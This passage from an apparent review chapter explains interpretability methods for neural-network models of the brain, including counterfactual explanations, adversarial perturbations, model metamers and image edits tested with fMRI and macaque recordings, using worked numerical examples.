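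Slow changes in blood flow make neighbouring scans similar regardless of the text, which can mislead researchers. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses only which parts of a text are close together, not the words themselves. When the test data were selected at random from the recordings, this model predicted brain activity about as well as a large version of GPT-2, or better. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, its score dropped to zero, while GPT-2's fell but stayed above zero.

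Both attribution studies guard against this. Rahimi's team tested on continuous stretches of a story, and Proietti's team held out whole stories in the second dataset. But Hadidi and colleagues found that, even with proper test data, word rate and position in the text could predict brain activity about as well as trained language models. Every word in the Harry Potter recordings appeared for half a second, so word rate is not a concern there, but position could still matter.

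The linear readout adds another source of uncertainty. It can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the layer, and two sets of weights may predict equally well but give different gradients. Proietti and colleagues chose the penalty on large weights by cross-validation. They also ran the whole pipeline using gradient times input with three random seeds, and the important words were almost identical each time. This is weak evidence of stability, because the language model was fixed and ridge regression has only one solution for a given dataset and penalty.

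The eight readers provide a better test because the team fitted a separate regression to each reader's recordings. In the two models the team examined reader by reader, the important words fell at similar positions for all eight. To test whether the scores of particular words are also stable, researchers could fit separate regressions to two halves of one reader's recordings and compare the scores on a passage that neither half includes.

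## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation is the input closest to the original for which the model gives a chosen different output. For a decoder that labels a brain scan "motor task", it could be a slightly altered scan that the decoder labels "emotion task". The difference between the two scans serves as the explanation. Saliency maps and attributions, by contrast, assign scores to the original input without changing it.

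### A target and a distance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find the changed input x′ by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The model's weights stay fixed, and the methods that normally adjust them during training adjust the input instead.

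For a linear model the answer is a formula. With weights w = (3, 4), the input (1, 0.5) gets a score of 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. A change δ alters the score by w·δ, and among changes of equal length, the one that points directly against w lowers the score most. The smallest change that brings the score to 0 is therefore

δ = (0 − 5) × w/‖w‖² = −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8)

The smallest change that alters the output has length 1 and gives the new input (0.4, −0.3). Anyone can confirm that the model outputs 0 for this input by running it, whereas an attribution is not guaranteed to state a fact about the model.

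The guarantee covers only the input that someone has run, and it doesn't show that the unchanged features are irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. In their examples, the counterfactuals changed the exam score for all the students but changed race only for the black students, even though the same network made all the predictions.

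A counterfactual can also change an input that carries no signal. The earlier decoder subtracts sensor 2, which records only noise, from sensor 1, so readings of 2 and 1 give an output of 1. The smallest change that makes the output −1 is (−1, 1), which changes the noise sensor, a suppressor variable, as much as sensor 1. If the brain signal itself had gone from 1 to −1, the readings would have changed by (−2, 0). That change also gives an output of −1, but the search doesn't return it because its length is 2 rather than 1.41.

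This is a problem for anyone who reads the changes as findings about the brain. *CFBrainAug* (2026), a method for diagnosing autism from fMRI, treats the brain connections that change most in a counterfactual as candidate biomarkers. In the two-sensor example, that rule would make the noise sensor a candidate as readily as the other sensor.

### The distance decides the answer

Every input with 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 gets a score of 0, so the first model has infinitely many counterfactuals, and which one is used as the explanation depends on how distance is measured. Straight-line distance gives the change (−0.6, −0.8), which involves both features. Adding up the absolute changes instead gives (0, −1.25), which involves only the second feature because it has the larger weight. If the first feature normally varies twice as much as the second, one might halve its changes before adding them up, which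 gives (−1.67, 0) and involves only the first feature.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in the law school data. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a predicted grade above the mean. These are the changed values that would make the prediction average:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
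| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer is impossible because a grade average can't be negative. It arises because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades adds little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest the third distance as a starting point because it tends to leave most features unchanged. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which a search can find by starting from different random points.

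Brain recordings also have no obvious measure of distance. A change of 1 microvolt at ten electrodes can count as smaller or larger than a change of 10 microvolts at one, depending on the measure chosen, so a counterfactual EEG is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

### Changes that people cannot see

The smallest change that alters a classifier's output for a photograph is often invisible. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and gives a picture a score of 5. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 in the right direction brings the score to 0, since 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that shift is slightly more than one of the 255 steps in a digital photograph. Flipping 50 pixels between black and white could also bring the score to 0, and people could see that change, but its Euclidean length is 7.1, compared with 0.5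 for the invisible one.

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an input, designed to alter a network's output. Wachter and colleagues point out that, with a suitable distance measure, finding one is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. They suspect that images altered this way lie slightly outside the space of real images, and argue that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original input.

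Adversarial perturbations are faithful in the sense that the network really does respond to them, but they are poor explanations because they don't tell people which visible features the network uses. Brain decoders are also vulnerable to such perturbations. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe tiny changes to EEG signals that cause errors in brain-controlled spelling programs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that adversarial perturbations can sway people too, though they affect machines far more.

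### Searching among realistic inputs

The usual fix is to search only among realistic inputs, using a generative model. This is a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. In the two-sensor example, only four pairs of readings ever occur: (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1). The closest realistic alternative to (2, 1) with an output of −1 is (0, 1), which leaves the noise sensor's reading unchanged. This matches the effect of a change in the brain signal, but it hides that the decoder uses the noise sensor.

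Realistic counterfactuals can mislead when features are correlated in the training data, because the edit reflects what the generator learned as well as what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier detects blond hair and ignores makeup, but nearly all the blond people in the photographs wear heavy makeup. A generator trained on these photographs may remove the makeup when it darkens the hair, which makes it look as if the classifier relies on makeup too. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe this problem in a classifier of celebrity photographs, where some methods changed a person's apparent gender along with the hair colour. Changing the hair and the makeup separately, and running the classifier each time, would show which of them affects its output.

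Restricting the search to realistic pictures doesn't rule out adversarial perturbations either. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) explain that a classifier's output can fluctuate between realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest change will exploit these fluctuations. Their method follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier until the original classifier's prediction changes. They also warn against judging counterfactuals by picture quality, because an ugly picture that reveals a classifier's reliance on the background is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't reveal it.

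A counterfactual search on maps of brain connectivity can produce an impossible input, because the correlations in a map constrain one another. If the activity of region A has a correlation of 0.9 with that of region B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. A search that sets it to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged produces a map that no brain could have. *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes* (2026) gives this kind of structure as the reason realistic counterfactual connectivity is hard to generate.

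### Counterfactual brain scans

*Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer* (Matsui, Taki and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to fMRI. The data came from 992 people who did up to seven tasks, including moving parts of the body, gambling and judging emotional faces. The team flattened each person's activity map for each task into a small picture and trained a convolutional network to name the task. The network named the task correctly for 478 of 518 maps it had not seen in training.

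They then trained a generator that takes a map and a target task and produces an altered map. Training rewarded altered maps that another network rated as real, that the classifier assigned to the target task, and that the generator could turn back into the original. The last requirement discourages unnecessary changes.

The generator switched the classifier's answer to a randomly chosen target task for 476 of the 478 correctly classified maps. A control, which added the difference between the two tasks' average maps at whatever strength worked best, switched only four. The generator also switched all 40 misclassified maps to the correct task, while the control switched two. The comparison favours the generator because it had learned to change this classifier's answers, whereas only the strength of the control was adjusted. The results show that the generator worked, but not that it found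 the smallest change.

One counterfactual revealed a probable flaw in the data. The classifier had mislabelled a map from the emotion task as "social". To correct the label, the generator mainly added activity at the back of the brain, where early visual processing happens. Matsui and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to recognise the pictures used in the emotion task rather than emotional processing.

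The generator did not fully avoid adversarial perturbations. When the team applied it to the same map up to eight times, a faint texture that looked nothing like brain activity sometimes emerged. They extracted 12 such textures and added them to other maps. On average, the classifier then chose the task associated with the texture 55% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. The generator may therefore change the classifier's output partly through patterns that no brain produces, even though the altered maps look real.

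### An EEG counterfactual and its controls

In *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals*, Inserra, Chalmeti and colleagues (2026) used controls that separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. Twenty-three people watched 18 film clips while wearing a 14-electrode EEG headset, then rated how pleasant (valence) and how exciting (arousal) each clip was. The team trained a recurrent network to tell high ratings from low ones. On people who were not in the training data, its balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold was only 55% for valence and 52% for arousal, where chance is 50%. The counterfactuals explain a weak classifier, though the team used only recordings that the network had classified correctly.

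The search changes a compressed code of the recording, and a decoder network turns the code back into EEG. Every search reached the target emotion in the code. But decoding the code without editing it changed the classifier's prediction for 37.9% of the valence recordings and 24.4% of the arousal recordings. A counterfactual in the code is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier responds to actual EEG until it is decoded and classified again. Among recordings whose prediction stayed the same after decoding without edits, the full method produced the desired change in 82% for valence and 57% for arousal.

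To keep the EEG realistic, the search also penalised unusual amplitudes, frequencies and links between electrodes. In one recording that the method changed from high to low arousal, activity between 8 and 13 Hz at an electrode on the left side of the head rose by 91%. This rise came from the penalties correcting the decoder's distortions, though it could easily be mistaken for a sign of low arousal. Applying the penalties without asking for a different emotion changed the amplitudes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.9999 across electrodes and frequency bands.

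After subtracting this correction, Inserra and colleagues found that edits at the edges of each six-second EEG window changed the network's prediction. Most of the remaining edit was in the first and last quarter of a second. Keeping only those parts, 8% of each window, preserved all 202 changed predictions, while keeping only the middle preserved 39.

The team then tested real recordings from four people per task. Replacing the middle five seconds of a window with EEG from another recording of the same person changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.0003 or less, compared with at least 0.15 when they replaced the whole window. This may be because the network processes each window forwards and backwards but passes on only its final state in each direction. The counterfactuals revealed a serious defect in the classifier but provided no information about emotion in the brain.

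### Model metamers, the reverse question

Researchers can also look for a large change that leaves the output the same. In the linear model with weights (3, 4), adding (4, −3) to the input (1, 0.5) gives (5, −2.5), which still scores 5. This change is five times as long as the one that brought the score to 0.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a deep network's activity at one stage for a natural image, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The result is called a model metamer, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that people see as the same colour. Because each stage depends only on the one before, all later stages match too, and the network gives both images the same label.

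If a network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, people should still recognise the object in its metamers. Feather and colleagues asked 22 people to sort metamers from five image networks into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, but those from the last stages looked like noise, and recognition fell almost to chance. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, and with image networks trained without category labels.

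People found the metamers of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations easier to recognise, though they still recognised those from late stages less well than natural images. Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of standard networks, which suggests that many of the changes a network is insensitive to are specific to that network. In line with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching the late layers of several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images.

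Feather and colleagues compared 26 image networks and found no significant relation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well the network predicted activity in visual areas. Unrecognisable metamers rule a network out as a full account of human recognition, but recognisable ones don't confirm it as one, because a network that merely copied its input would also produce them.

Encoding models have metamers too. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted models based on 80 image networks to fMRI from two visual areas and grouped the networks into 15 families. They made 9,000 images that preserved the brain responses predicted by one family, then measured how much each family's predictions changed. On a scale where 1 is the average squared difference between the predictions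 for two unrelated images, the change was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. At least some of these models must therefore incorrectly predict which image changes leave the brain's response the same.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to measure a person's metamers, which nobody can compute from their brain. The program alters a photograph step by step, using a network only to choose the direction of each change, and adapts to whether the participant can tell the two versions apart. People were less sensitive to changes in the texture statistics of the network's early layers than in those of its late layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the network matches human vision less well in early processing.

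### Changing an input or a unit

All of these methods change the input, so they show what a network responds to but not how it computes the response. Suppose two networks each have units a and b that copy the input x, but the first network outputs a and the second outputs b. Changing the input has the same effect on both outputs, so no counterfactual or metamer of the output can distinguish the networks. Setting a to 0 can distinguish them, because it changes only the first network's output.

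If changing a unit inside the network alters the output, this supports the claim that the output depends on that unit for this input. It doesn't show what normally activates the unit. A lack of effect is hard to interpret, because another unit may be enough to produce the same output.

A researcher can combine the two kinds of change by running the original input again but giving one unit the activity it had for the counterfactual input. If the output switches, that unit is enough to transmit the effect of the change. In the first example network, the output switches for unit a but not for unit b.

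The 2026 method by Bender and colleagues also starts with an edit inside a network, but it produces a changed input. It alters one component of an image network's internal representation, turns the result into a picture, and runs that picture through the classifier under study. This showed that a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars responds to a view down a receding railway track. The edit aims to change one thing at a time, which makes the picture easier to interpret. But it doesn't identify which of the classifier's units respond to the track, because in this example the edited representation belongs to a different network.

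Neither kind of change establishes a mechanism in the brain, but changing a unit can suggest an experiment. For example, Goldin and colleagues removed the ON filters from their retinal network and then blocked the ON pathway in real retinas with a drug.

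## From the model to the brain: testing edited and synthesized images

Researchers often explain an encoding model in order to learn about the neurons it predicts. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The encoding model accurately predicts how the neurons respond to new photographs.
2. The explanation, for example a heat map that highlights faces, is faithful to the model.
3. The neurons therefore respond to faces.

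The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. For example, model A might respond to faces and model B to round shapes, when faces are the only round things in the test photographs.

| Image | Model A (faces) | Model B (round shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 10 | 10 |
| House | 0 | 0 |
| House with a face added | 10 | 10 |
| House with a ball added | 0 | 10 |

The two models make identical predictions on photographs of faces and houses, even though faithful explanations show that one responds to faces and the other to round shapes. Only the picture with the ball can show which model describes the neurons.

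Adeli and colleagues use their model's accuracy to reason about the brain. They compared a version with one attention rule per brain region to a version with a separate rule for each point on the cortical surface. The finer version's gains in prediction were almost entirely in early visual areas, which they take as a sign that higher areas may receive information region by region. But if all the points in a face area respond to the same faces in these photographs, separate rules would improve predictions there very little, however the brain routes the information.

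### Different models with equal scores

To test how much researchers can learn from prediction scores, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. They showed this target network 3,200 images and treated 3,000 units in each layer as recorded neurons. They tried to predict these units' responses from six candidate networks, including convolutional, recurrent and transformer designs. One candidate always had the same design as the target, so it should have scored highest.

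For most layers it did, but for several layers in three of the targets, a network with a different design predicted the units better. In one case, the scores suggested that a network without feedback connections was recurrent. A neuroscientist with the same scores from a brain would have inferred feedback connections that weren't there. The conditions were unusually favourable, since the data contained no noise and the correct design was among the candidates.

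On real recordings from macaques, 15 networks scored nearly the same, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in each of three visual areas. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks built to imitate its known properties did clearly better. AlexNet predicted the macaque neurons at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different random start, so this kind of score may have little room to improve.

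Researchers can be wrong about a network's design and still be right about the feature it responds to, because networks with different designs could respond to the same things. This argument fails when models with equal scores respond differently to images outside the test set, as happened with the fMRI models that had conflicting gradients and metamers.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found similar ties in human data. They compared 47 networks with fMRI data from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. A network counted as tied with the best if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. Several networks tied for best in most brain regions, although some were trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, others to match pictures with captions, and another to estimate the three-dimensional layout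 of a scene.

To separate them, the team looked at how scores vary across regions. Suppose activity in one person's V1 has similarities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 to three successive areas in other people. Two networks both score 0.8 on V1, but across the three areas the first scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The first network's pattern correlates with the brain's at 1, and the second's at −0.33.

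The real patterns were stable from person to person, but no network reproduced them as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, the family of video networks with the best overall scores, no longer qualified in most regions. This test is stricter than a single score, but it still relies on responses to a fixed set of videos, so a network could pass it while responding to round shapes instead of faces. Höfling and colleagues call for causal tests as well.

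### Showing the image to a brain

The direct test is to compute an image that should change the response, show it to an animal or a person, and measure what happens. Researchers can synthesize the image or edit an existing one.

Activation maximization synthesizes an image by starting from noise or plain grey and adjusting it along the model's gradient until the predicted response stops rising. The result shows what the model responds to most, but it isn't a counterfactual, because there is no original to compare it with. If the synthesized image activates a face area more than a photograph of a house does, the reason could be its content, contrast, colour or texture.

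The experimenter adds a change δ to an image x and compares the responses to x + δ and x. Since everything else stays the same, the change must cause any reliable difference. This works best when the edit is small, because a search that starts from a photograph and continues to the highest possible prediction may end at much the same picture whichever photograph it started from.

### Synthesized images and videos

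*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) tested synthesized images with human fMRI. The encoding model took about 78,000 features from 21 layers of Inception V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response to two hours of film clips. To bring out what distinguishes each of five brain regions, Shinkle and Lescroart subtracted the five regions' average weights from each region's own. They then adjusted a grey image in 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response of one region, without a generative model to keep the picture realistic.

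In both of the people whose own models had produced the images, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for that region than to those made for the other four. The difference was significant in three regions for one person (a face, a body and a scene area) but only in the face area for the other. The team also made images from the average prediction for four people and showed them to four other people. In that test, the difference was significant in the face area, the body area and V3, an early visual area.

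These results support the model's account of what broadly drives each region, most consistently for the face area. But neuroscientists already knew that face areas respond most strongly to faces, and the experiment included no ordinary photographs, so it can't show whether the synthesized images work better than a photograph of a face. Next to a known scene area, the images for some voxels resembled upright bodies, a newer finding that is still untested.

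Researchers have also synthesized images with diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) reports that people confirmed the content of the images made for each brain region. This does not show that the regions respond to those images.

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended synthesis to video. The program generates two-second videos from text prompts, keeps the prompts whose videos have the highest predicted responses, and recombines them. Replacing each finished video with its still first frame lowered the predicted response by 0.61 units in MT, an area sensitive to motion, but by only 0.14 in a face area. The comparison is sensible, but all these responses are predictions from the encoding model, and the team leaves tests on real brains for later. Such tests matter here because the encoding model uses V-JEPA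 2, whose pattern across regions differed from the brain's in the study by Höfling's team.

### An edit tested in the scanner

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) started with photographs predicted to have almost no effect on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and altered them to raise or lower its response. The encoding model averaged the predictions of models fitted to eight people. They used its gradient to change a compressed code of each photograph, and a diffusion model turned the code back into a picture. A second encoding model, which had not guided these changes, selected the images to show.

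Six new participants saw 65 images of each of five types, and saw each image twice. The types were the two sets of edits, the neutral originals, the natural photographs with the highest predicted responses, and those with the lowest.

| Comparison | Amygdala response | p |
|---|---|---|
| Raising edits and neutral originals | Higher for the edits | < 0.001 |
| Lowering edits and neutral originals | Lower for the edits, not significant | 0.088 |
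| Raising edits and lowering edits | Higher for the raising edits | < 0.001 |
| Raising edits and highest-ranked photographs | No significant difference | 0.870 |
| Lowering edits and lowest-ranked photographs | No significant difference | 0.741 |

The edits raised the response as predicted, but choosing good photographs worked about as well. These statistics average over the participants and use the images as the sample, so they are stronger evidence that the effect would hold for similar new images than for new people.

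Both the raising and the lowering edits evoked stronger responses in some visual areas, including V4, than the natural photographs used for the same aim, perhaps because the generated pictures had bright colours and textures. Comparing an edit with its original therefore mixes the intended change with the generator's side effects. Comparing raising with lowering edits removes much of this problem, and the responses to the two differed clearly. Another useful control would be to pass the neutral photographs through the generator with their codes unchanged.

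The edits were also far from minimal. The raising edits mostly produced people with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth, while the lowering edits produced buildings and vehicles. Longer searches often converged on very similar pictures, so Chen and colleagues stopped at the first point where the average predicted change reached 95% of its maximum. Stopping there kept more of the original pictures, but they still changed in many ways at once.

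### Edits checked only on existing data or predictions

The other generator-based edits have not yet been tested this way. BrainACTIV (2024) uses a diffusion model to alter a reference photograph in ways expected to raise or lower a chosen brain region's activity. Keeping much of the original makes the result easier to interpret than a synthesized image, but the reported effects are on predicted fMRI responses.

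In *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) edited images using existing recordings from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. The animals had seen 5,760 pictures of objects in eight categories. A network compressed the activity into a code of 24 numbers, divided into four groups of six. To see what a group represents, the team changed its numbers and had a diffusion model alter a picture to match. They guided the model to maximise the mutual information between the picture and the changed code, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other.

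Changing the first group rotated the object, and changing the second could turn a face into a strawberry. This is partly because the team had trained the first group with rotation labels and the second with category labels. Changing the other two groups, which had no labels, altered details of appearance, and the effect depended on the object. For example, the same change to one group could shift a face's gaze but smooth a strawberry's texture.

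Wang and colleagues compared their edited pictures by eye with those from three other methods of guiding the edits, one of them based on BrainACTIV. They report no recordings of the animals viewing any of the edited pictures, so the edits illustrate what the compressed code has learned from the recordings but don't test whether the neurons would respond as the code implies.

The edits in *Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) are easier to describe in words. Chen and colleagues broke the features of a large vision network into 1,000 prototypes, which are recurring visual patterns such as faces, buildings or kitchens. A weighted sum of the prototypes predicted fMRI responses in eight people, and a diffusion model trained only on images turned the prototypes back into pictures. Removing the 20 prototypes with the largest weights for face areas erased faces and left most of the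 scene intact. Strengthening them added eyes and mouths to objects, and swapping them between two parts of the feature grid moved a face.

The final test, which the paper calls a "close-loop experiment", used the encoding model's predictions rather than measured brain responses. The team strengthened face or body prototypes in 1,000 images each, generated the pictures, and passed them back to the encoding model. Predicted responses in face areas rose by 0.81 relative to the unedited reconstructions, compared with 0.24 when the team strengthened random prototypes. In body areas, the figures were 0.61 and 0.16.

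Much of this difference follows from how the team chose the prototypes. If the predicted response is 2 × face + 0.1 × kitchen, adding 1 to the face prototype raises the response by 2, while adding 1 to the kitchen prototype raises it by 0.1. The experiment still tests whether the change survives being turned into a picture and back into prototypes. The design would work well in a scanner, because comparing edited pictures with unedited reconstructions cancels most of the generator's side effects.

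### Small changes from robust networks

The most precise measurements on real neurons come from edits made without a generator. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of sites, usually about ten, in the IT cortex of three macaques. On the first day, the animals saw at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the team took a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, fitted it to the recorded responses, and used its gradient to edit new photographs. The next day, the animals saw the original and edited versions, usually 40 times each.

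An edit was meant to raise the response of one site, or of a chosen combination, and leave the rest alone. Let Δ be the list of changes in response at n sites, and let u be a list of length 1 that describes the target. The intended and unintended effects are

intended = Δ·u

unintended = ‖Δ − (Δ·u)u‖/√(n − 1)

If only the first of three sites is the target and their responses change by 4, 1 and −1, the intended effect is 4 and the unintended effect is √(1² + 1²)/√2 = 1. The team expressed the responses in standard deviations of the sites' responses to ordinary photographs, and a range of four standard deviations covers nearly all of the responses to those photographs.

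In one example, a site that fired 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the edited versions. When the team edited the same photographs to target a different site, the first site's response changed little. This is a strong control, because unfamiliar-looking noise would not raise the response of whichever site the experimenter had chosen.

For combinations of sites, the average intended effect was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the unintended effect. When the team averaged the responses over images first, the ratio rose to 4.9, because the unintended effects varied from image to image. In three of the four experiments behind these figures, eight of the ten target combinations were the easiest according to the model, so the effect for a random combination may be smaller.

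The model correctly predicted which combinations would be easier to raise, but it overestimated the size of the effects. Errors in fitting the network to the sites can cause a large overestimate even when the network itself is correct. In a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the same network, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was still five times lower than predicted.

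In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested people's perception instead of neurons. They changed photographs so slightly that researchers had expected people's judgements to stay stable, then asked people what the pictures showed. Changes computed from ordinary networks had little effect, but those from adversarially trained networks often made people misidentify the object or see a category the experimenters had chosen in advance.

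An ordinary network can therefore recognise photographs well and still be sensitive to the wrong changes. This and the IT recordings strengthen the case for computing saliency maps from adversarially trained networks.

### What a successful edit leaves open

If an edited image reliably evokes a stronger response than its original, the change caused the increase, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the change was responsible. In the opening example, adding a face to a house raises both models' predictions to 10, so a stronger response to the edited image would be consistent with either model.

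The same question applies to the amygdala edits on a larger scale, because faces, expressions and backgrounds changed together. An experimenter could separate the effects of three features by making all eight versions of a scene (2 × 2 × 2), with and without each feature, and measuring the response to each version. This would also show whether the features interact, for example if a region responds to a smile only on a human face. Ten features would require 1,024 versions, so the experimenter has to choose which features are worth testing.

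Images on which competing models disagree, such as the house with the ball, test them more efficiently. Han and colleagues recommend designing images for this purpose. For example, an experimenter could test whether changing one part of a picture affects the response to a distant part. This would help distinguish a network that combines distant parts from one that works locally.

The IT edits are nearly invisible and vary with both the photograph and the target, so their success confirms many of the model's predictions without identifying a feature that anyone can name. A large change in IT activity also need not change what the animal sees. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same perception, but they didn't have the monkeys report what they saw, and they recorded only a few sites in an area of about ten million neurons.

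An edited image also doesn't show which circuit produces the response. The signal passes through many stages after the eye, so the amygdala might respond to a face through a fairly direct pathway or because the person pays more attention to it. fMRI is too slow to tell these apart. The IT recordings used spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, which rules out some explanations but not feedback between areas. Identifying the pathway requires changing the circuit itself, as Goldin's team did in the retina.
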